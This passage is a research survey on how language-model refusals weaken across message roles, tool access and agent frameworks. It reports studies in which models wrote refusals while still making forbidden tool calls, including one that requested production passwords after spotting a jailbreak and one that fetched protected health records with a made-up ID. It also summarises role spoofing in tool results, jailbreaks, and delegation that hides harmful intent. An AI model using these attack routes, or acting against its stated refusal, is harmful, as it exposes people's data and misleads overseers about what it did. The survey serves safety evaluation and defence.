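Obeying an instruction in a tool result and complying with a harmful request are different failures, though researchers often treat them as one problem. *IH-Benchmark* (2026), for example, describes how both prompt injections and jailbreaks can count as failures of the instruction hierarchy. An agent that ignores a web page's instruction to email a customer list to a stranger may have judged the request harmful, or it may ignore even harmless instructions from web pages. Only the first is a refusal, and only a refusal would still protect anyone if the same instruction came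 in a user message.

Many studies now measure which instruction a model follows when instructions conflict, but very few test whether it refuses the same harmful request in every role. No published study seems to have put one set of requests into the system, user, assistant and tool roles in turn.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, come closest. They gave models malicious tasks from part of AgentDojo, first as user requests and then inside tool results, where the text imitated both the style and the formatting of a user message. The models carried out this share of the tasks, in percent:

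| Model | Sent by the user | In a tool result, imitating the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6 | 29.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9 | 45.2 |

For four of the six models, the real role made almost no difference. Opus 5 left about 70% of the tasks undone in both columns, so its low rate in the second column isn't evidence that it detected where the text came from. The table omits results for the same tasks in a tool result without the disguise. It also doesn't separate refusals from tasks the model may have been unable to do. The tasks range from plainly malicious to fairly innocent, so carrying one out for a user isn't always wrong.

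The main evidence on the assistant role is the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, in which the model rarely stopped once its own turn contained the start of a harmful answer. That experiment tests whether a model continues a harmful answer it appears to have started, which is not quite the same as testing how it responds to a harmful request placed in the assistant turn. There is even less evidence on harmful requests in the system role.

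### Messages from other agents

A model that identifies roles correctly can also go wrong if the framework has assigned the wrong role to a message. This happens easily when several agents work together. The common chat roles don't include one for "another agent", so frameworks often put that agent's messages in the user role.

AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents, converts a chat message into a "UserMessage" before passing it to a model, according to *autogen_agentchat.messages*. The original message has a field for its source, and developers can have the sender's name written in front of the text. *POIROT* (2026), a system in which agents work out which of them caused a failure, relabels the history for each agent so that its own messages appear as the AI's and its peers' messages appear as a human's. Sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts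 the sender's name in square brackets at the top of the message. In *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), a notation for writing down what agents receive, the user role covers external input, observations and tool results. OpenAI also defines the user role loosely, partly as a "catch-all" for data that a developer wants to provide.

Frameworks have good practical reasons to deliver one model's output to another as a user message, since an agent has to act on the tasks it receives and models act on user messages. But this undoes part of the ranking of roles, because text that a model writes has no authority under OpenAI's rules, yet gains a user's authority when a second model receives it as a user message. If the first agent copied a sentence from a web page, that sentence has moved from the tool role to the user role, and the second model would be following its training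 by obeying it. A name prefix preserves some information about the sender, but only as ordinary text, which an attacker can imitate. Ye and colleagues found that plain statements about who was speaking could raise the Userness of the text that followed.

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.5 declined an instruction it found in a file, but a GPT-5.5 subagent carried it out after receiving it as a user message. This is a single example, and the subagent started with a new context, so it may also have lacked the first agent's information about the danger. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) reports that every model in one test obeyed malicious commands from a peer agent, including models that had resisted the same commands from users or documents. The tested models are now old. Both results suggest that refusals can depend on the apparent sender,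 which OpenAI's root rules are supposed to prevent.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares three ways a framework can handle outside text: passing it through unchanged, enclosing it in a marker that labels it as data, and filtering or rejecting it. It recommends marking the text as data and never counting it as the person's consent, though the text may still influence the model. Stricter filtering would remove some hidden instructions but would also block legitimate messages between agents.

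### Whether stronger labels would help

The argument for stronger role marking starts from the fact that the input already shows which role each piece of text belongs to. Message content can't contain the special tokens that mark turns, so a model can identify the role by finding the most recent of these tokens and reading the role after it. Edelman and colleagues point out that a two-layer transformer could do this. They also list proposals for making roles harder to miss: adding a role signal to every token, leaving gaps in the position numbers between messages, or giving each role its own stream of text. The researchers who developed these methods report better resistance to prompt injection, but they did not test them against text that imitates special tokens.

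Ye and colleagues doubt that better labels will be enough, because the models they studied already had labels but relied on style instead. They argue that current defenses mostly teach models to recognize known attacks, which fails when an attack looks new and can also cause over-refusal. For example, a model that has learned to reject all requests to upload files will also reject the user's.

Edelman and colleagues' results support a milder version of this, since style doesn't dominate in every model. They asked models whether snippets of a conversation came from a tool, using misleading style in some cases and imitation markers in others. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever fooled by style but often by markers, while GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by style. Training against one cue did little for the other. After Qwen3.5-27B was trained to resist misleading style, its accuracy reached at most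 36.2% on a few kinds of imitation marker and did not improve on imitations of Qwen's own format. Training on imitation markers didn't help with style at all. In both cases the model did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so a test limited to that kind would have made the problem look solved.

They propose leaving the model unchanged and checking it from outside. The software that runs a model knows the true role of every message, so it can compare that role with a probe's reading and raise an alarm when they differ. Their probes separated clean conversations from disguised ones almost perfectly, and worked best when trained on conversations made of random tokens. This seems more promising than another round of training on known attacks, but it only detects text that passes for another role. It also relies on the framework's labels, so it would miss a message from another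 agent that the framework had labeled as the user's.

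## The same request in a chat and with tools available

Most tests of refusal send a model a harmful request as a chat message and judge the written answer. With an agent, the tool calls matter too. Several studies from 2026 test whether a model that refuses in words still makes the tool calls. It often does, but how frequently depends a good deal on the system prompt and on how researchers count these cases.

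### Refusing in words and calling the tool anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six leading models in six simulated workplaces, including a drug trial, a law firm and a school. In each workplace, the model had four or five tools, some of which returned planted confidential data. Each workplace had seven harmful requests, ranging from a plain demand for the data to role-play and invented emergencies. The researchers also varied the system prompt, the wording of the task and whether software blocked forbidden tool calls, and added legitimate requests as a control. This gave 17,420 usable runs.

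They scored each run $x$ twice. A run was safe in its tool calls (TC-safe) if the model attempted no forbidden call. It was safe in text (T-safe) if the final message contained a refusal and none of the planted data. The benchmark takes its name from runs that were safe only in text:

$$\text{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x).$$

All six models sometimes refused in text but still attempted a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorized. With a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those (79.3%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

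The researchers judged only the final message, so the refusal they recorded came after the calls. A model may therefore have looked something up, realized what it was and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the call is already the violation, since a real query reaches the database as soon as it runs. That seems right for patient records or passwords. Some models also recognized the danger before they acted. In one run, Claude identified a role-play jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls.

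Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same combination in open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They gave seven models 296 harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that could fetch the page. The models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their calls, ranging from 0% for Mistral 7B to 46.6% for Mistral Nemo 12B. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, so they also judged the answers that followed the calls. On average, 74.5% were harmful.

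A model can comply with a harmful request without calling the tool. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, yet it gave harmful answers to 67.2% of them, mostly using information learned in training. A test based only on tool calls would have ranked it as the safest of the seven models.

### Conditioned divergence

GAP has no chat-only version of its requests, so it can't show whether a model would have refused without the tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each underlying request appears in three versions, as plain chat, with tools, and with tools plus more pressing or jailbreak-like wording. Each model received 384 harmful requests in all three versions. The study used twenty fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls, such as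 those that asked for protected health information or left out a required approval.

Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let $\mathcal{T}_R$ be the set of harmful triples whose chat version the model refused, and let $m$ be one of the two versions with tools. Then

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\left|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\}\right|}{\left|\mathcal{T}_R\right|}.$$

Qwen3 14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). When it received those 289 requests with tools and normal wording, it made an unsafe call on 150, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%. The table gives the corresponding counts for all five models, calculated from the published rates. The last column covers the requests each model had not refused in chat.

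| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call on those, with tools | Conditioned divergence | Unsafe-call rate on the other requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 289 | 150 | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 167 | 48 | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 292 | 67 | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 243 | 32 | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 256 | 25 | 9.8% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to safe action. This is clearly true across models, since Qwen and Llama refused almost the same number of requests in chat but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Within a model, refusal in chat is somewhat informative. All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat. Llama's rate on those requests was less than half its rate on requests it had not refused, while Qwen's was only about ten percentage points lower.

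Command R7B's low figure is partly due to a general tendency not to use tools, or an inability to use them. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on just 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Some of its apparent safety would therefore disappear in a framework that got it to use tools more.

Ordinary requests produced most of the gap. Adding pressure to the wording raised Qwen's divergence to 65.7% and Mistral's to 34.7%, left Llama and Command R7B unchanged, and slightly lowered Gemma's. In one ordinary request, a user asked Gemma to pull a patient's full record quietly, without an access request. Gemma wrote that it couldn't do this, cited privacy rules and asked for the patient's ID. In the same turn, it called the record tool with a made-up ID and requested the protected health information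 too.

### System prompts and blocked calls

A short addition to the system prompt can change these results a lot. Cartagena and Teixeira compared three versions. The neutral one told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced one added that the model should check authorization before any call and explain why it could not comply if a request seemed to break privacy rules. The tool-encouraging one told it to call the relevant tools first and to use them proactively. The share of runs without a forbidden call, in percent, was:

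| Model | Neutral | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

The difference between a model's scores with its best and worst prompts ranged from 21 points for Claude to 57 points for GPT-5.2. A framework that adds its own system prompt could therefore change a model's score by this much without changing its weights or the user's request.

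Much of the variation comes from how often the models used tools at all. Claude made no call in 74% of its neutral runs. When Cartagena and Teixeira looked only at runs with at least one call, all six models fell between 11% and 24%. They take this as a sign that safety reasoning is similarly limited across models. Their interpretation is hard to judge because, in most of the workplaces, any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counted as forbidden, so a model that used the tools had few ways to be scored as safe. DeepSeek's odd result has a related explanation. For unknown reasons, it made no calls in 35% of runs when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, up from 7%.

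Gupta and colleagues also tried three kinds of system prompt. Safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence in all five models, from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. Encouraging tool use roughly doubled divergence in Mistral and Command R7B and slightly lowered it in the other three. Nawal and colleagues put warnings in the system prompt, the tool's description or both, which reduced harmful calls by 14.2 points on average. With both warnings in place, models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests. Safety instructions therefore help, but their effect varies so much that results from one model are a poor guide to another.

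Developers can also block forbidden calls from outside the model. Cartagena and Teixeira found no reduction in attempts when they did this, as no model's rate of safe runs changed by more than 4.5 percentage points. Their sample could only reliably detect a change of 10 to 13 points, so they may have missed a small effect. The design also gave blocking almost no chance to deter attempts, because the model had no information about it until the software denied a call, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. A test of deterrence would have to disclose the blocking beforehand or count attempts after the first denial. Blocking did serve its main purpose, since with the neutral prompt the share of runs in which planted data reached the user fell by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model.

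### The refusal direction when tools are present

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the gap also appeared in the internal activations of their five models. They computed each model's refusal direction from the chat prompts and measured how strongly each prompt activated it just before the model began its answer. In four models, average activation along this direction was lower with tools than in chat. The fifth, Llama, showed no clear change.

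Within each model, low activity predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86. A prediction like this doesn't show that the low activity caused the call, so the researchers also restored the signal. For each prompt with tools, they overwrote the activity along the direction with its value from the matching chat prompt, and counted how many unsafe calls went away:

| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Because the model made no call | Because it made a safe call |
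|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| Command R7B | 34% | 29% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 87% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 9% | 3% |

(The parts don't always add up because of rounding.) Most unsafe calls remained after the change in four of the five models. The exception was Gemma, which made few unsafe calls to begin with. Where the change worked, it mostly stopped the model from calling a tool, and 80% to 96% of the calls the models still made were unsafe.

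For a harmful request, making no tool call is a good outcome, and it is what a refusal would look like. But pushing activity along the direction far enough to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of harmless calls in Mistral and Llama. In Mistral, a weaker push reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts and left harmless tool use unchanged.

The direction may not control refusal in all five models. Removing it made Command R7B, Mistral and Llama refuse less in chat, as expected, but made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Only Command R7B's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' check for side effects on harmless prompts. Nawal and colleagues had similarly mixed results with a direction taken from written refusals. Pushing models along it reduced harmful tool calls by 71.4 points in Mistral Nemo but increased them by 11.9 points in Qwen2.5 7B. Written refusal and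 the decision to call a tool seem to share some mechanisms, but how much they share depends on the model.

### What else changes when tools appear

Gupta and colleagues' comparison changes the wording of the prompts as well as the presence of tools. Their chat prompts don't mention tools, while the matching prompts used with tools often name one and ask the model to use it. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two changes. A model may treat an order to use a particular tool as more of a command than a general request for the same information.

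Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the prompts the same. They built a simulated bank whose rules forbade any transfer over $1,000 and any attempt to get around the limit by splitting a payment. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B received each request without tools, with tools that allowed violations, and with tools that blocked them, for 1,500 runs in all. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, it made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was framed. Mistral's rate was between zero and 76%. (The abstract credits both models with perfect compliance in text, but Mistral gave bad advice in up to 18% of runs for some kinds of request.)

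In one example, the user wanted to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Without tools, the model replied that the transfer was over the limit, but with tools, it sent two payments of $1,000.

This comparison is cleaner, but the two conditions still measure different things. A model without tools can't make a forbidden transfer, so the researchers could only count bad advice. Quoting the limit is also an easy answer when the model can't act. The prompts were ordinary business requests that happened to break a rule, and a model trained to refuse fraud might not recognize them as harmful.

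Yu and colleagues also argue that guardrails hide bad intentions, because Llama attempted 82% of the forbidden transfers in one group of requests but completed only 41%. They give both rates for 100 runs, although the design had 50 runs per condition. If they pooled the blocked and unblocked runs, half of the runs could not have ended in a completed transfer, and the completion rate would be half the attempt rate for that reason alone.

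Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, noticed that this design lacks a condition in which the model can see the tools but has to answer in words. They added it. Their requests came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and they left the text of each request as it was. Only the system prompt, the list of tools and a closing instruction changed. That instruction asked either for an answer in plain prose or for tool calls. Refusal rates on the harmful requests, in percent, were:

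| Model | Chat | Agent-style system prompt, no tools | Tools visible, asked for prose | Tools visible, told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
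| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

Telling a model that it was an autonomous agent barely lowered refusals. Showing it the tools accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even though the instructions asked for prose, and for 35% to 88% when the system prompt also encouraged tool calls. The rest of the drop came with the explicit order to act. This is the best evidence so far that having tools available affects refusals separately from the wording of the request.

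The scoring has a weakness because the method changes when tools are added. In the two conditions without tools, a second model judged refusals. In the conditions with tools, the result depended on whether the model called a function tied to the harmful task. The fall in refusals can't be due to a lenient judge, because a model had to make a real call to count as complying. But a model that wrote a refusal and made the call anyway would also count as complying, and the earlier studies show that this is common.

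Some of the high chat refusal rates in the first column may also reflect a general tendency to refuse, rather than caution about harm. In chat, the models refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests. AgentHarm's tasks call for tools, so a model without any may decline because it can't do them, but Rodríguez and colleagues separated these cases and did not count them as refusals.

The internal measurements fit this. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also worked fairly well with tools (an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91), so the models still represented harm internally. But with tools, it took a stronger harm signal to produce a refusal. Most models refused in chat almost regardless of how harmful a request scored along this direction, while with tools they refused mainly the requests that scored as most harmful.

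Rodríguez and colleagues found that activity along their harm direction also fell when tools were available, but it changed no more than activity along randomly chosen directions. Adding tools shifts a model's activations in general, so the weaker refusal signal that Gupta and colleagues found may be part of that shift.

### Harmless tools and a native system

One way to avoid the scoring problem is to use tools that can't carry out the harmful request. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that read both images and text this way in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*. A typical request combined a picture of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. The tools could zoom in on the image, label objects, read text or run code on it. The same judge decided whether the final written answer was a refusal, both with and without tools.

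All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them, on all three benchmarks. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, with a range of 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest failure rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. These effects are much smaller than most of those in the studies of harmful tool calls. The models and requests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the larger gap in those studies probably comes from giving the model a way to carry out the request.

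The prompts with and without tools differed slightly, so Takehi and colleagues varied the tools and the prompt style separately on five closed models. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points with a minimal prompt and 4.2 points with a structured one. The structured prompt alone added at most half a point.

The researchers built the agent framework themselves, so some peculiarity of it might have caused the failures. To check, they compared Gemini 3 Flash with Google's own tool-using version, Agentic Vision. The failure rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, a larger increase than for any of the 11 models in the researchers' framework. This is fairly good evidence that the framework wasn't to blame, although outsiders can't see which tools and instructions Google uses, or what else differs between the two versions.

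A fake zoom tool that always returned the original image produced almost the same failure rate as the real one (34.2% against 34.0%), so the content of the tools' output was apparently not the problem. Takehi and colleagues suspect that the request has less influence on the model as the conversation grows. Among requests that a model refused without tools, failures became more common with each additional tool call. The causation could partly run the other way, since a model that is about to refuse does not need to keep zooming in. Repeating the user's request and image just before the final answer was a better test, and it lowered the failure rate in every model, by 7.6% on average.

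Tools also changed how answers began. Takehi and colleagues looked only at requests that a model refused both with and without tools. Without tools, 55.6% of the answers opened with a direct refusal and 25.8% with a safety concern. With tools, 52.3% opened by describing the image. Those answers still ended in a refusal, but the refusal came later in the answer, where Qi and colleagues' results suggest that safety training is weaker.

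## The same model bare and inside an agent framework

Tools are only one part of what an agent framework adds, so some researchers have tested entire frameworks by giving the same requests to a model called directly and to the same model inside a framework. Two of these comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. One found that two common kinds of framework had almost no average effect on safety scores. The other found that the success rate of attacks on a model rose from 2% when it was called directly to 72% inside one framework.

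### Three frameworks and four benchmarks

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave 2,617 test items to six leading models, first directly and then through three simple frameworks. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data so that nobody could later choose an analysis for its striking results. Gringras then departed from the plan by adding Mistral, switching to a different statistical model, and replacing one set of questions after realizing that it did not test a safety property.

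The first framework, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and tool calls for up to five rounds. Its only tools here are a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In the multi-agent framework, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy may revise it once. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

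Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when called directly, 75.1% in ReAct, 75.0% in the multi-agent framework and 68.6% in map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than two percentage points as negligible, so a framework counted as equivalent to a direct call if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in safety rate lay between −2 and +2 points. ReAct and the multi-agent framework each lowered safety by 0.8 points, and both met this test. This is a stronger result than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small. Map-reduce lowered safety by 7.3 points.

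A "safe" answer means something different on each benchmark, however, and the pooled figures hide large effects. The table gives $\Delta$ for each benchmark, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Safe answer | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Correct, without relying on a stereotype | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | True, where a misconception is tempting | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
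| Sycophancy | Doesn't side with the user's stated views | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | Refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The multi-agent framework came out as equivalent because a loss on BBQ offset gains elsewhere. Its critic was instructed to look for bias, among other things. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on BBQ questions where the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those where the right response was to say that it didn't. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the reviewers' instructions. Strict instructions to check for bias lowered BBQ accuracy by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral), while minimal instructions never changed it by more than four points. The critic's effect resembles over-refusal, since models became too cautious to give an answer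 that was in the passage.

ReAct's small average loss comes almost entirely from the last row, the only one about refusals. That row combines 375 harmless requests with 125 harmful ones, so its score can rise even when a model refuses fewer harmful requests. Map-reduce raised the score largely by making models refuse less. GPT-5.2, for example, went from refusing 57.1% of the harmless requests to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusals of the harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. Because there are three harmless requests for every harmful one, a framework that cut both refusal rates by ten points would raise the score by five points.

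Gringras describes the four measures (bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal) as proxies for safety and leaves compliance with harmful instructions to future work. Less than 5% of the items are harmful requests, so the pooled results don't show whether frameworks make models less likely to refuse them.

Gringras also acknowledges a conflict of interest. Claude Opus 4.6 built much of the test software and was one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduces the loss from map-reduce to 5.6 points.

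### How splitting a task changes the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, which explains much of the damage from map-reduce. The framework asks the model to break a question into sub-questions, and each worker call receives only its own sub-question. In the 150 map-reduce runs that Gringras traced, 75 of the original questions had answer options, but the options reached the first worker in no runs, the second in three and the third in five. The final call received the full question with its options, but by then the workers had effectively answered a different question.

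To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items with five models. The table shows the number of safe answers out of 200. The last column is the share of the loss recovered by giving the options back, or $(\text{restored} - \text{split})/(\text{direct} - \text{split})$.

| Model | Direct | Split | Split, options restored | Loss recovered |
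|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The restored prompts also told workers to consider the options, so restoring the options may not explain all of the improvement. Still, other results are consistent with the missing options causing the drop. LangChain, a widely used framework, has a version of map-reduce in which the workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ items with DeepSeek, it lost 4 points, while Gringras's version lost 28. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause, since asking models to reason step by step without splitting the question changed their scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

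So a good part of the 7.3 points comes from a fault in how the framework passes on a test question, not from a change in what the model is willing to do. Anyone who runs these models in such a framework would still get the worse answers.

Losing part of a question can also help. On the sycophancy items, Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 49.0% of the time when called directly and 32.2% in map-reduce, while Llama 4's rate rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average over five models hardly changed, so it doesn't predict what either model will do. Gringras found a possible reason in the sub-questions. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in 50.4% of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama did so in 25.8%. When Llama left them out, it resisted 35.8% of the time, against 12.4% when it included them. A worker that isn't given the user's opinions can't defer to them, which could explain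 how the same framework improved one model and harmed another. However, this is only a correlation, and the final call still received everything.

An agent that receives only one piece of a harmful task may not be able to tell what the whole task is for. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 hazardous tasks, running each model first alone and then as a pair of agents. The first agent received the task and could delegate it, while the second saw only the delegated instruction. The share of tasks carried out in full rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek V3.2, from 14.3% to 63.3% for Qwen3-Max and from 22.5% to 36.7% for GPT-5. It fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

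Some of these increases may come from harmless work, because a task counted as carried out if the second agent did everything in its instruction, even when the first agent had rewritten that instruction to remove the harm. GPT-5 passed on the harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so much of its 36.7% could be harmless, though Ying and colleagues conclude that the rewriting often left some harm in. DeepSeek's increase is harder to explain this way. It passed on the harmful intent in 65.3% of tasks, and the second agent refused or left unfinished only 12.2% of all tasks, so the pair must have carried out at least 53% of the tasks with the harm intact. Delegation may not be the only cause of the increases, because the first agent was also under pressure to get results that the single agent did not face.

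### Findings that depend on the scorer

A program can score the multiple-choice benchmarks by comparing the chosen option with an answer key. XSTest and OR-Bench have open answers, and the scoring method made a large difference for them. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras searched the answers for refusal phrases, which departed from the preregistered plan. In the later version, Gringras used a language model as the judge. The two methods agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Two different judge models agreed much better, at 0.86.

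Gringras checked five exploratory findings with both methods and found that the phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. The phrase search gave a leak rate of 39.3% for calls inside a framework, compared with 4.4% from the judge. DeepSeek appeared to become 14.2 points softer on borderline requests under the phrase search, but 3.6 points stricter under the judge. Only the fall in over-refusal under map-reduce was about the same with both methods (15.3 points with the phrase search, 13.7 with the judge).

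Gringras blames the long reasoning that models write in agent frameworks, which a keyword search tends to count as partial compliance. This kind of error is especially a problem when comparing frameworks, because a framework changes how a model writes. A scorer sensitive to style will therefore produce a difference between frameworks even if the model's willingness to help hasn't changed.

Simpler scoring can go wrong too. In a small pilot with existing frameworks, Gringras's code sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for a multiple-choice answer. Answers from OpenAI's Agents SDK were long and often triggered the error, while CrewAI's were usually a single letter. Fixing the bug reduced the gap between the two frameworks' scores on a test of factual recall from 48 points to 15.

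### Harmful requests in science frameworks

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested refusals of harmful requests much more directly. They took five published agent frameworks for chemistry and biomedical research and ran four GPT models in each. The 50 requests asked, without any disguise, for ways to make a chemical compound more harmful. Each model answered every request three times, and an attack counted as successful if the judges found at least one of the three answers harmful. ASR, in percent, was:

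| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No framework | 2 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Biomni | 24 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| STELLA | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 50 | 28 | 4 |

Counting the best of three attempts raises the ASR. If each answer counts separately, GPT-5.2's ASR in DrugAgent is 50.0% instead of 72%. That is still far above the 1.3% measured the same way without a framework, even though the model's weights and the requests are the same.

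GPT-6-Luna's ASR hardly changed in any framework, but its refusal rate did. Without a framework, it explicitly refused 46.0% of the requests, compared with only 8.7% in DrugAgent. In three of the other frameworks it refused more often than without one, up to 64.7% in ChemToolAgent. These rates come from a keyword search, so they may be unreliable for the reasons Gringras found. Even so, something other than explicit refusal seems to keep GPT-6-Luna's ASR low. Its remaining answers might be incomplete, wrong or harmlessly general, and Lee and colleagues could not determine which. If its ASR is low because the model lacks the ability to answer, a better framework could raise it. Lee and colleagues also ran an adaptive test that reworded requests based on the model's earlier answers. In that test, all five frameworks raised the ASR of the three newer models, including GPT-6-Luna, so its steady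 ASR on direct requests does not prove that it is robust.

Greater scientific ability doesn't explain the increases. On 50 difficult science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% without a framework and 76% in STELLA, where its ASR stayed the same. It scored only 28% in DrugAgent, where its ASR was highest. The low score also makes it unclear how useful DrugAgent's harmful answers would be. All three judges were versions of GPT-5.5 with different instructions, and Lee and colleagues say that experts still need to check whether the chemistry is correct.

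Lee and colleagues don't know which part of a framework causes the change. They switched off external tools in STELLA and Biomni, and memory in STELLA, using two of the models and the adaptive test. Most of the increase remained each time. This is a little surprising, since Rodríguez and colleagues found that visible tools alone weaken refusals. The frameworks' instructions or repeated calls may matter more in this setting. But removing one part of a framework can disrupt the others, so these trials can't show which part is responsible.

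### Earlier evidence from retrieval agents

Earlier work had already found that a framework can weaken refusals of openly harmful requests. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the simulated bank) compared four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with retrieval agents built on them. Two versions of the agents searched the web, one using Agno and the other AutoGen, and a third used Agno to search Wikipedia.

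They also tried a safety prompt. It told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before writing a search query, and to check its answer for problems afterwards. Refusal rates on the harmful requests from XSTest, in percent, were:

| Model | No framework | Agno, web | Agno with safety prompt | AutoGen, web | AutoGen with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 96 | 55 | 77 | 82 | 85 |
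| Llama 3.2 3B | 98 | 88 | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 | 78 | 93 | 83 | 95 |
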